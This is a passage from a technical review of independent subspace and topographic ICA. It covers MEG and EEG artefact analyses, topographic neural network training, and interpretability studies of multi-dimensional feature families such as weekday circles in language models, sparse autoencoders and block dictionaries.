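Cadieu and Olshausen next modelled changes in phase, using a second layer of 100 components that learned which phases tend to change together. Some of these components moved the whole patch in one direction, whatever it contained, while others stretched or warped part of it. A few had no clear interpretation, and some probably came from motion too fast for the frame rate.

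This model assumes the circular distribution, so the experiment does not test it. The quarter-cycle relation was not built in, and repeated runs gave qualitatively similar results. But the 400 pairs contain 800 features for 400 pixels, so the mixing matrix cannot be inverted and the uniqueness theorem for subspaces does not cover this case.

### Artefacts in an MEG recording

Brain recordings allow a somewhat stronger check when the experimenters arrange some of the sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues analysed two minutes of magnetic recordings (MEG) from 122 channels, made while a volunteer blinked, moved the eyes sideways and clenched the teeth for 20 seconds. These actions produce artefacts, which are strong signals that do not come from the brain.

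They reduced the data to 20 dimensions, kept frequencies between 0.5 and about 45 Hz, and ran topographic ICA on a ring. The neighbourhood weights fell off smoothly and covered about half the ring. The signals themselves were very similar to those that ordinary ICA had found in the same data, so the new information was in their order:

- **Biting.** Seven signals from the jaw muscles were next to one another, in an order that followed the side of the head they came from. This cluster appeared in practically every run.
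- **Eyes.** The signal for sideways movements was next to the signal for blinks. This grouping appeared quite often, but less reliably.
- **Heartbeat and watch.** The heartbeat was next to the signal of a digital watch one metre from the sensors. Other starting points did not consistently give this result, and Hyvärinen and colleagues considered it a coincidence.

If 20 signals were arranged at random on a ring, seven particular signals would form one unbroken group about once in 3,900 arrangements, while two particular signals would be neighbours about 11% of the time. A single run is therefore good evidence for the muscle cluster but weak evidence for any pair. The eye signals are credible mainly because they were neighbours in repeated runs.

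The muscle cluster also shows how much the order depends on the experiment. If two signals with variance 1 are silent except during the same 20 of 120 seconds, their shared variance σ² is 6 for a sixth of the time and 0 otherwise. The covariance of their energies is then 36/6 − 1 = 5, even if the signals are unrelated while they are active. If the volunteer had clenched the jaw and blinked during the same 20 seconds, the eye signals might have joined the muscle cluster. Topographic ICA groups signals that are active together, and the recording alone cannot show whether they have a common cause or the experiment just timed them together.

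### Independence and mean independence in EEG

Researchers often score separations of EEG recordings by how much dependence remains among the components. In *A Framework to Evaluate Independent Component Analysis applied to EEG signal*, Frank and Makeig (2022) released the test suite that Delorme and colleagues used to compare 22 algorithms. On the suite's measures of mutual information, the recent algorithm Picard performed similarly to the older Infomax. *Spectral independent component analysis with noise modeling for M/EEG source separation* (2020) scores separations of recordings from 15 people by both the remaining dependence and how well each component matches a single current source.

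Scores based on remaining dependence can mislead if the true sources are dependent, as in the simulations of Ribot and colleagues where ICA failed. Scores based on the match to a current source avoid this problem, but they assume that each source occupies one small area.

Ribot and colleagues compared independence with pairwise mean independence on one session from a public EEG dataset, with 91,648 observations from 64 electrodes. They kept the five largest principal components, which contain 93% of the variance, and whitened them.

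They then measured how well each set of components fits each assumption. The distance to an assumption is the size of the fourth-order cumulants that should be zero under that assumption, divided by the size of the whole cumulant tensor. Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance ranges from 0, for a perfect fit, to 1.

| Method | Distance to pairwise mean independence | Distance to independence |
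|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| New algorithm, assuming mean independence | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Same algorithm, assuming independence | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| FastICA | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| JADE | 0.34 | 0.54 |

No method made the components close to independent. Even with JADE, which did best, entries that independence requires to be zero accounted for about 29% (0.54²) of the tensor's squared size. With the new algorithm, entries that mean independence requires to be zero accounted for less than 1% (0.09²).

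Some of this difference would appear in any data. With five sources, independence requires 65 of the 70 distinct entries to be zero, while pairwise mean independence requires only 20. In a random tensor with no preferred directions, the average shares of these entries would be 65/70 and 20/70, which correspond to distances of about 0.96 and 0.53. The principal components come close to both values, so they appear to fit neither assumption better than arbitrary directions do. The algorithm can also adjust ten angles to reduce the 20 entries, which would lower the distance even for a random tensor. Judging the distance of 0.09 would require comparing it with the result of the same search on data without mean independent sources.

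The two numbers in the third row come from different solutions, so they understate the drawback of assuming independence. Ribot and colleagues ran each method that needs a starting point 50 times and reported the best value in each column separately. The solution with a distance of 0.55 to independence had a distance of 0.18 to mean independence, not 0.10. An analyst who chose the most independent components would therefore get a noticeably worse fit to mean independence, the weaker assumption.

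Fifty starting points may also have been too few, since five sources needed about 1,000 in the simulations.

Ribot and colleagues also looked for the artefact that a blink leaves in EEG, and one of the new algorithm's five components matched it. This shows that the algorithm can recover a strong, familiar signal, but gives no reason to prefer it to ordinary ICA, for which researchers commonly use the same check. The other four components have no comparable reference, and a small distance to mean independence cannot show that they are the true sources.

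## What happens when networks are trained with subspace or topographic structure?

A neural network passes data through layers of units. A typical unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. Researchers can add a subspace or topographic term to the loss so that units form groups or an ordered layout during training. The uniqueness theorems in earlier sections assume a single invertible linear mixture, so they do not cover these networks. What is known about these networks comes from experiments.

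### Subspace layers for video

In 2011, Le, Zou and colleagues trained a network to recognise actions in films, such as running and eating (*Learning hierarchical invariant spatio-temporal features for action recognition with independent subspace analysis*). Its filters respond to small blocks of video. Each pooling unit computes the norm of one group of filter responses, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Training minimises the sum of these norms while keeping the filters orthogonal. This is equivalent to maximising Hyvärinen and Hoyer's spherical likelihood with the exponential density.

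Keeping the filters orthogonal takes time proportional to the cube of the input dimension, which makes large video blocks impractical. Le and colleagues therefore trained the first layer on blocks of 16 × 16 pixels and 10 frames. They applied this layer at overlapping positions in larger blocks, reduced the dimension of the outputs with principal component analysis and ran subspace analysis again on the result. Training took one to two hours.

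The first layer's pooling units responded similarly when phase changed but were selective for orientation and stripe width, as in the earlier experiments with photographs. Most also responded best to a particular speed. The features beat the best previous published results on four benchmarks. They scored 53.3% on Hollywood2, against 50.9% previously, and 75.8% on a set of YouTube videos, against 71.2%. Beating the previous result on KTH, another of the four, required first discarding low-activity background regions. Removing the second layer lowered the scores by about 3 to 4 percentage points on the three benchmarks where this was tested.

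The competing methods mostly used hand-designed features, so the benchmarks show that the learned features were useful but not how much the subspaces contributed.

### Topographic pooling in a large image network

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used overlapping neighbourhoods instead of separate groups. They trained a network with a billion weights on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube. It had three stages, each of which filtered its input, pooled the responses over 5 × 5 neighbourhoods and normalised the local contrast. The loss for one stage and one input x was

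‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + 0.1 Σⱼ √(ε + qⱼ),

where W₁ and W₂ are the encoding and decoding weights and qⱼ is the local energy in neighbourhood j. The second term is the topographic ICA objective with its sign reversed. The first term penalises responses from which the input cannot be rebuilt, and it replaces the requirement that the filters be orthogonal. Neighbouring filters also covered overlapping parts of the image, whereas in topographic ICA every component receives the whole patch.

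Le and colleagues tested how well single units in their network could separate 13,026 faces from about 24,000 other images. The best unit was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would score 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 linear filters scored 74%. The best unit's response was also robust to changes in the size, position and viewing angle of a face. When they removed training images with detectable faces, the best score fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned this selectivity from unlabelled faces. Other units reached about 75% for cats and 77% for human bodies.

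They then trained the network to sort labelled photographs into 22,000 categories. It reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 13.6% for the same network without the earlier training on unlabelled images.

These results provide little evidence about topography. Removing the contrast normalisation lowered the face score to 78.5%, but there was no matching test without pooling. Ordinary deep autoencoders scored at most 72.3%, but they differed from this network in other ways too. A good face detector also does not show that neighbouring units form an ordered map.

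### The topographic variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder is a pair of networks. An encoder converts each input into a probability distribution over hidden variables, and a decoder rebuilds the input from them. The hidden variables usually have independent Gaussian distributions. Keller and Welling (2021), in *Topographic VAEs learn Equivariant Capsules*, replaced them with topographic sources. Apart from constants and a learned offset, source j is

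tⱼ = zⱼ / √(Σᵢ uᵢ²),

where the sum runs over the neighbourhood of j. All the zⱼ and uᵢ are independent standard Gaussian variables, so the usual training method still works.

Neighbouring sources share some of the uᵢ, so their energies are correlated. Without the offset, this is the topographic ICA model with φ(y) = 1/√y and squared Gaussians as hidden variables, except that a nonlinear decoder replaces the mixing matrix.

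Keller and Welling first trained the model on handwritten digits, using 5 × 5 neighbourhoods on a sheet with opposite edges joined. After training, neighbouring sources responded most strongly to digits of similar class, slant and width.

They then divided the sources into separate rings, which they call capsules. The rings are independent subspaces in which the sources are ordered. The training data were sequences in which an image changed step by step, for example by rotating. The model shared the uᵢ across time but moved them one position around the ring at each step. This encourages a ring that is most active at position 4 to be most active at position 5 one step later.

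On images of simple shapes, Keller and Welling measured the correlation between how far the activity moved around the rings and how much the image had changed:

| Change in the image | Shifted sharing over time | No sharing over time | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Vertical position | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Orientation | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
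| Size | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The model in the first column received two thirds of each sequence. Shifting its activity further around the rings produced the missing images almost perfectly.

The rings thus followed the changes only with the shift over time, not with energy correlation within single images alone. The data suited this shift unusually well, because every sequence was a closed cycle with as many steps as a ring had positions.

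### Three different meanings of "similar"

Most later topographic networks come from neuroscience, where one theory holds that the brain places cells with similar responses together to shorten its wiring. The losses based on this idea reward linear correlation or similar weights instead of energy correlation.

For example, topographic ICA tends to place two filters for the same stripes, a quarter of a cycle apart, near each other because they are active in the same patches. The other two criteria, response correlation and weight similarity, give no reason to make them neighbours, because their responses are uncorrelated over all phases and their weights are nearly orthogonal. A filter and its negative always have equal energies, but the correlation of their responses and the cosine similarity of their weights are both −1.

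The difference is smaller for units whose outputs are never negative. Two such units that tend to be strongly active together usually have correlated outputs as well as correlated energies.

Keller, Gao and Welling (2021), in *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, compared two of the principles directly. Using features from the image network AlexNet, they trained a topographic autoencoder and TDANN, a network whose loss rewards linear correlation between neighbours. Both produced clusters of face-selective units, similar in size and density. Keller and colleagues suggest that the two approaches may be connected because both rely on local correlation, though the autoencoder uses correlations of energies and TDANN uses correlations of activations. Face clusters are therefore not specific evidence for the topographic ICA principle.

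### Losses based on linear correlation

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied the linear principle to a language model with 12 blocks of layers. They placed the 784 units of each layer at random on a 28 × 28 grid and added the loss

½(1 − corr(r, d)).

The list r contains the correlation between the activations of every pair of units in a small region, and d contains the inverse of the distance between each pair. Suppose units A, B and C stand in a line, with correlations of 0.8 for A and B, 0.8 for B and C, and 0.3 for A and C. The inverse distances are 1, 1 and 0.5, so the two lists are perfectly correlated and the loss is 0. Swapping the positions of B and C raises the loss to 0.75.

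To test for clusters, Rathi and colleagues measured how differently each unit responded to verbs and nouns. They computed Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random map and near 1 when neighbours have very similar values. Moran's I was 0.48 with the spatial loss and 0.11 without it. They also blurred the activations to imitate a brain scan, which raised the values to 0.81 with the loss and 0.60 without it. Blurring alone can therefore make a map look much more ordered, so the unblurred comparison is more informative.

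*Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model that gets its spatial order from local connections rather than a correlation loss. Rathi and colleagues found a Moran's I of 0.66 for verbs and nouns in this model, but only about 11% of its units distinguished the two significantly. A map can therefore be smooth even if most of its units distinguish the categories only weakly.

In vision, *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) extends the TDANN approach to video and reports ordered maps of movement direction.

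In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) added a similar loss to an existing model for video, sound and text. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters for faces, scenes, speech and other categories. Suppressing the 10% of vision-layer units most selective for faces reduced face identification almost to zero but left the other categories largely intact.

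After each layer, Topo-Omni multiplies the activations by a trainable square matrix to place them on the sheet, then applies the pseudo-inverse to map them back. If the matrix is invertible, the second step undoes the first, so the matrix can reduce the spatial loss without affecting the model's output. For example, if y₁ and y₂ are independent with variance 1, the new units y₁ and y₁ + 0.5y₂ have a correlation of 0.89, and y₁ and y₂ can still be recovered from them. The order on the sheet can therefore come from the matrix alone, even if the original units are independent.

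### Losses based on similar weights

In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) trained image and language models with a loss that depends only on the weights. The weights from one input to all the units on the grid form a picture. The loss falls as the cosine similarity between this picture and a blurred copy rises, so neighbouring units receive similar weights. Similar weights tend to produce linearly correlated outputs, but the loss does not measure energy correlation.

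Deb and colleagues found that the face and body selectivity maps in an image network were similar (0.79), while the face and scene maps were opposed (−0.41). When they applied the loss in about the same places as TDANN does, accuracy dropped by 3%, compared with 6% for TDANN. At the strongest setting, accuracy dropped by 25%. One type of language model scored about as well as its baseline on a grammar test.

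In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) penalised the squared difference between the weights of adjacent units in an image network. For each of 20 classes, they took the 16 units that responded most strongly and copied their activations from an image of that class into the network while it processed another image. This changed the network's output 2.79 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random units did, compared with 1.68 times in the baseline. Single units did not become more selective for classes.

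The researchers chose the 16 units by activity rather than position, and the units were only 6% closer together than in the baseline. The stronger effect therefore does not necessarily come from compact clusters.

In the comparisons below, the cost in accuracy ranged from nothing measurable to five percentage points:

| Network | Neighbours should have | Test | With topography | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
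| Topographic autoencoder on AlexNet features | Correlated energies | Bits per dimension (lower is better) | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| TDANN | Correlated activations | Image classification | 40.5% | 45.5% |
| TopoLM | Correlated activations | Grammar (BLiMP) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TopoLM | Correlated activations | Language tasks (GLUE) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Topo-Omni | Correlated activations | Images, sound and text (OmniBench) | 43.8% | 43.7% |
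| Image network of Ranka and colleagues | Similar weights | Image classification | 59.6% | 61.2% |

### Does an imposed order reveal a natural one?

If units are ordered after training with topographic structure, this is not evidence that units in ordinary networks are ordered too. In an ordinary fully connected layer, swapping two units along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 784 units therefore has 784! equivalent arrangements, and a unit's position in the layer has no meaning.

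As expected, the networks trained without a spatial loss did not place similar units near each other. In the baseline of Ranka and colleagues, units that responded to the same class were 10.60 grid steps apart on average, compared with 10.62 for random units. Keller and colleagues found that the face-selective units of ordinary AlexNet were scattered at random. These results do not show that the units are unrelated, because even closely related units would be scattered if their positions were arbitrary.

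Evidence of natural groups has to come from measurements that don't depend on the units' positions, such as the energy correlations between units in a network trained without the spatial loss. Researchers can also rearrange the units of a trained network into a map. Deb and colleagues note that this doesn't change the network's representations, so any similarity between neighbours must have existed before the units were rearranged.

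Training with a spatial loss, by contrast, can create the similarity. Deb and colleagues measured effective dimensionality, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix. Two uncorrelated units with variance 1 have an effective dimensionality of 2, but a correlation of 0.8 reduces it to 1.22. In both image and language models, those with smoother maps had lower effective dimensionality. Ranka and colleagues likewise found that the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 167 to 142.

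Units can become selective without a spatial loss. Ordinary AlexNet has face-selective units, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a version of Topo-Omni trained without the spatial loss matched the response profiles of human brain regions about as well as Topo-Omni itself did.

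## Do trained networks contain feature families that behave like independent subspaces?

Researchers look for natural groups of features in an ordinary trained network by analysing its activations, ignoring the positions of the units. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, a layer produces a vector x of d activations. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this token is a day of the week", that the network represents in some part of this d-dimensional space.

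The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the form used by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, an encoder computes N numbers called latents, f = σ(Wₑx + bₑ), where σ is a nonlinear function. A decoder then forms the reconstruction x̂ = W_d f + b_d. Training minimises

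‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S(f) grows with the number or size of the active latents.

Each latent contributes a multiple of one column of W_d, just as each source in ICA contributes a multiple of one column of A. But N is usually much larger than d, so W_d has no inverse, and the loss encourages sparsity (few active latents) rather than independence.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always appear together. Any two directions that span the plane of two such features reconstruct the activations equally well, as in the block ambiguity of subspace analysis.

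### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to some of the inputs, and they call the feature active on those inputs. A feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift of the origin split its vector into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

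- The feature is separable, which means that a and b are independent while it is active. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of place names as an example.
- The feature is a mixture, which means that its distribution combines two non-overlapping distributions, one of which has b = 0. Their example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time.

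Separability resembles reducibility in subspace analysis, but the mixture condition has no counterpart there. Suppose that half of the time the first coordinate lies between 1 and 2 while the second is zero, and that the roles are reversed the other half. The points form two perpendicular line segments. Independent coordinates can produce parallel segments or a filled area, but not this shape, so subspace analysis treats the pair as a single irreducible subspace. Engels and colleagues would count it as two features. The two definitions can disagree in the same way about larger families of mutually exclusive features.

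The definition from Engels and colleagues also covers only inputs on which the feature is active, whereas subspace analysis covers all inputs. In the first section's shared-scale example with coin flips, the two sources are zero together half of the time, so the pair is irreducible over all samples. Over only the active samples, the sources are two independent coin flips, so the pair is separable. Latitude and longitude behave similarly, because both are missing whenever a token is not a place name.

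A third difference is that Engels and colleagues allow only rotations, while subspace analysis allows any invertible map. If s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniformly distributed, the pair (s₁, s₁ + s₂) fills a parallelogram that no rotation turns into a rectangle. Under their definition, this pair is irreducible, even though subtracting the first coordinate from the second recovers the independent sources.

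Real features rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a two-dimensional cloud of points comes to each. For separability, they rotate the cloud through 1,000 angles, estimate the mutual information between its coordinates at each angle and take the smallest value. For mixtures, they find the band around a line that contains the largest share of the points, with the band's half-width set to a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. An irreducible feature should have high mutual information at every angle and no band that contains a large share of its points.

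### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues applied these tests to the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction.

In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group of features, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century in two others. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first measured how strongly the feature was active. When the first component is included, the shape is closer to a cone.

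Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combined the two tests. Combining the tests differently moved the months to 105th. Engels and colleagues did not know why they had found so few interpretable groups of this kind. They tested only planes formed by neighbouring principal components, so they could have missed families that need more dimensions.

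They then tested whether the models use the circles in calculations. They used one set of prompts about days of the week, such as which day comes two days after Monday, and a similar set about months.

| Model | Correct on weekdays (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing among the valid answers | 7 | 12 |

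GPT-2 has the circles but did about as well as guessing, so finding a circle does not show that a model calculates with it.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues fitted a plane in which the days lay around a circle, then changed the activation directly by moving it from one day's point to another's. They also replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts, so that no other part of the activation could carry information about the original day. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The plane was therefore enough to carry the information about the day.

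Fitting this plane required labels for the day each prompt mentioned. Engels and colleagues therefore also tried the plane they had found by grouping dictionary directions in layer 8 of Mistral, and used the labels only to locate the days within it. They measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so lower values mean a stronger effect. In layer 8, the average was −2.01 with the dictionary's plane and −2.58 with the fitted one. When they used the same two planes in layer 6, the average was −2.32 with the dictionary's plane and 0.03 with the fitted one, so the dictionary's plane evidently captured something that the two layers share.

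The circle also includes positions between the seven days. In a later layer of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. This makes the feature less like a mixture of seven mutually exclusive features.

These results show dependence within a family. Engels and colleagues also hypothesise that the activations are sums of many mutually independent, irreducible features, but their tests do not measure dependence between families.

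### How a dictionary can break up a family

A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle by placing many latents around it, each active on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from an artificial circle and found that the loss kept falling gradually as they added dozens of latents. They worried that autoencoders might use their latents to divide a few common families finely and miss rarer features.

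Their mathematical model assumes that the i-th most common feature is active with a probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. The autoencoder distributes its N latents to minimise the total expected loss. If α < β, the number of features it finds grows in proportion to N. If β < α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a single divisible feature took most of the latents, and an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

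Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped falling at about 2d latents for a d-dimensional feature. The autoencoder had probably learned a set of axes, with two latents per axis, one for each direction. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, because the intensity of the weekday feature also varies.

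If real autoencoders represent a circle with four latents that point along the positive and negative axes of its plane, the search by Engels and colleagues would miss many families. The search grouped latents by cosine similarity because they expected an autoencoder to learn many similar directions for each circle. These four latents have cosine similarities of 0 or −1 with one another, so the method would not group them. This is one possible reason the search found so few families.

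Evidence from real networks is mixed. In public autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B, few latents pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. For the image network InceptionV1, a sizeable fraction did, but Michaud and colleagues note that some of these latents could be duplicates.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to estimate α from how often the latents of two Gemma autoencoders were active. The frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. In their model, however, the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the model does not allow. The measurement therefore cannot show whether real autoencoders lose features in this way, and they leave that question open.

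Dividing a circle among latents can also hide its energy correlation. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of tokens, and its points are then spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Over all tokens, the squares of its two coordinates have a correlation of 0.29, because both are zero 90% of the time. But if eight latents each cover an eighth of the circle, no two of them are ever active together. A researcher who grouped latents by co-activation would therefore treat them as eight separate features, although they belong to one two-dimensional family.

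Co-activation can still be informative when a dictionary does not divide a family so cleanly. *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (Clarke et al., 2024) studies latents that occur together. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) cites both that paper and Engels and colleagues' work as evidence of subspaces for days, months and years.

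### Dividing the whole space into subspaces

Huang and Hahn, who do not start from a dictionary, expect features to form groups whose members exclude one another, while features in different groups are independent. For example, the previous token can be only one word at a time, but that word may be independent of its position in the text. They compare such a group to one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues. But the mixture condition rules out mutual exclusion, so the irreducible subspaces of subspace analysis are a better match.

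A small network was first trained to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and at most one feature per group was active at a time. The network represented the two groups in perpendicular subspaces. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, the subspaces were no longer fully perpendicular, because features from different groups were rarely active together and so seldom interfered.

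Huang and Hahn find such subspaces from activations alone by rotating the activations with an orthogonal matrix and dividing the new coordinates into groups. For each activation, they measure the distance to its nearest neighbour within each subspace, then choose the rotation that makes these distances small on average. Points in a subspace with one group of exclusive features lie on a few lines and have close neighbours, whereas points in a subspace that mixes two groups are more spread out.

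This objective is closely related to independent subspace analysis, although Huang and Hahn do not cite the ICA literature. The goal of subspace analysis is to find the rotation that minimises the sum of the subspaces' entropies, which can be estimated from nearest-neighbour distances.

The match is not exact, because an entropy estimate uses the logarithms of the distances, while Huang and Hahn use the distances themselves. Multiplying all activations in one subspace by ten would add only a constant to its entropy but would make that subspace count ten times as much in their objective. They also rotate the activations without whitening them first, so they can separate only groups whose subspaces are already perpendicular.

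To set the subspace sizes, the method starts with small subspaces of equal size (32 dimensions each in GPT-2 Small). During training, it estimates the mutual information between every pair of subspaces, divides it by the pair's total number of dimensions, and merges pairs for which this normalized value is above a threshold.

Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small using two tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had traced. In one, the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. In the other, it must give an end year later than a start year. Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the start year, and copied the resulting activations into one subspace at a time. If a single subspace holds the information, copying that subspace should have a much larger effect than copying any other.

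They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect. They considered values above 0.6 good. The table shows averages over five tests, with and without corrections for the subspaces' size and variance.

| How the subspaces were chosen | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
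| Nearest-neighbour method | 0.71 |
| Groups of sparse autoencoder latents | 0.56 |
| Principal components (two arrangements) | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

In the test with years, copying one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5 points.

The advantage over sparse autoencoders is less certain than the averages suggest. Huang and Hahn used the same five tests to choose the best of 24 settings for their method, and the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. They chose the baseline's settings the same way, from 13 options. Without the corrections for size and variance, the autoencoder groups did better on two of the five tests, scoring 0.73 against 0.63 and 0.74 against 0.50.

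Many of the subspaces had a recognisable role. Of the eleven in one layer, one mostly represented the previous token, another the position in the text, and a third the topic. Two had no clear interpretation.

The method also found subspaces with distinct roles in larger models. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that contradicted what it had learned, such as a claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model followed the prompt about 60% of the time. When they replaced the activations in a 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, the model followed the prompt every time. Disrupting information from the prompt in that subspace had no such effect, but a separate 64-dimensional subspace was important for that information.

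Huang and Hahn estimated the mutual information between subspaces and found that it fell significantly during training, in GPT-2 and in both larger models they tried. But their method can leave considerable dependence between subspaces. With the threshold of 0.04 they used for GPT-2, two 32-dimensional subspaces can share up to 0.04 · 64 = 2.56 nats (about 3.7 bits) of information without being merged. Checking pairs also misses dependence that appears only among three or more subspaces, as in the earlier example of three bits.

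The method does not test whether a subspace can be split further. Its subspaces in GPT-2 all have at least 32 dimensions, so a weekday circle could only be a small part of a larger subspace. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that a finer division might reveal more.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

Another approach keeps the large dictionary but replaces single directions with small subspaces. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call these subspaces blocks. Their decoder forms

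x̂ = z₁D₁ + … + z_GD_G,

where the rows of D_g span block g and z_g contains the coordinates within it. Two of their three versions keep only the k blocks with the largest norms ‖z_g‖ and minimise ‖x − x̂‖². The third uses a threshold and adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the norms. Maximising Hyvärinen and Hoyer's spherical likelihood with the exponential density minimises the same sum, and Fel and colleagues cite that work as a forerunner.

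The axes inside a block are arbitrary, as in subspace analysis, so Fel and colleagues use principal components to describe how a block's contribution varies. The uniqueness theorem for subspaces does not apply to their dictionaries, because they have thousands of blocks for 768 activations.

To justify counting blocks instead of directions, Fel and colleagues assume that each block is active with probability π, independently of the others, and that an active block's coordinates are uniformly distributed in a ball of volume V. If the noise has variance v, the most probable code for a known dictionary minimises

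½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = v log[V(1 − π)/π].

Independence between blocks is thus an assumption of the method. None of the results below tests it.

Fel and colleagues tested the models on artificial data made by adding together a few known shapes at a time, including circles, spheres and single directions. They matched each shape to the unit that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that unit could reconstruct. The three block models averaged between 93% and 97%, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder averaged 53%. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because a single direction can capture at most half of the variance of a uniform circle.

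The test also included a model that assigns each activation to only one subspace. It recovered 38% of the variance this way, but 88% when Fel and colleagues added the contributions of its subspaces together. The model had therefore learned suitable subspaces but combined them in the wrong way.

For the image network DINOv3, the true features are unknown, and larger blocks always improve the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy with each model. The total includes the bits used to identify the active units, give their coordinates, correct the remaining error and store the dictionary. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than those from single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested.

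Specifying which blocks are active takes fewer bits than specifying the same number of directions separately. Choosing 8 of 4,096 three-dimensional blocks takes about 81 bits, while choosing 24 of 12,288 directions takes about 247. But Fel and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of units, so the single-direction model had fewer directions in total. Specifying the active units therefore takes the same number of bits in both models, and the block model's advantage must come from a smaller remaining error.

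Fel and colleagues also allowed blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many each one used by its stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. The stable rank averaged about 3. This supports the idea that many visual features need more than one dimension, but it does not show that the blocks are irreducible. A block containing two independent sources of equal variance would have a stable rank of 2, even though subspace analysis would split it.

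A clearer example of an irreducible family comes from InceptionV1, which has neurons that detect curves at different orientations. Each neuron or sparse autoencoder latent responds to a narrow range of orientations, but Fel and colleagues found a single block that responds to all of them. As a curve turns through a full circle, the block's contribution circles once in one plane, twice in a second and three times in a third. These planes account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance.

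If the curve's angle is uniformly distributed, positions in different planes are uncorrelated but strongly dependent, because the position in the first plane determines the angle and therefore the positions in the other two. Principal component analysis could treat the planes as separate, but their dependence is a good reason to group them in subspace analysis. The stable rank can also understate a family's size. The three planes here have six dimensions, but if the variance is split evenly within each plane, the strongest direction accounts for 29.5% of the total, so the stable rank is only about 3.4.

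Several other methods build on the same idea. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) studies a version in which the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, so training learns only the blocks. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty on the singular values of each block, which lets the block's effective dimension adapt to the feature. The paper proves that a wide enough block can represent a whole feature and that, under its assumptions, minimising the loss recovers the feature's subspace. The loss contains only the reconstruction error and this penalty, so it does not measure dependence between blocks.

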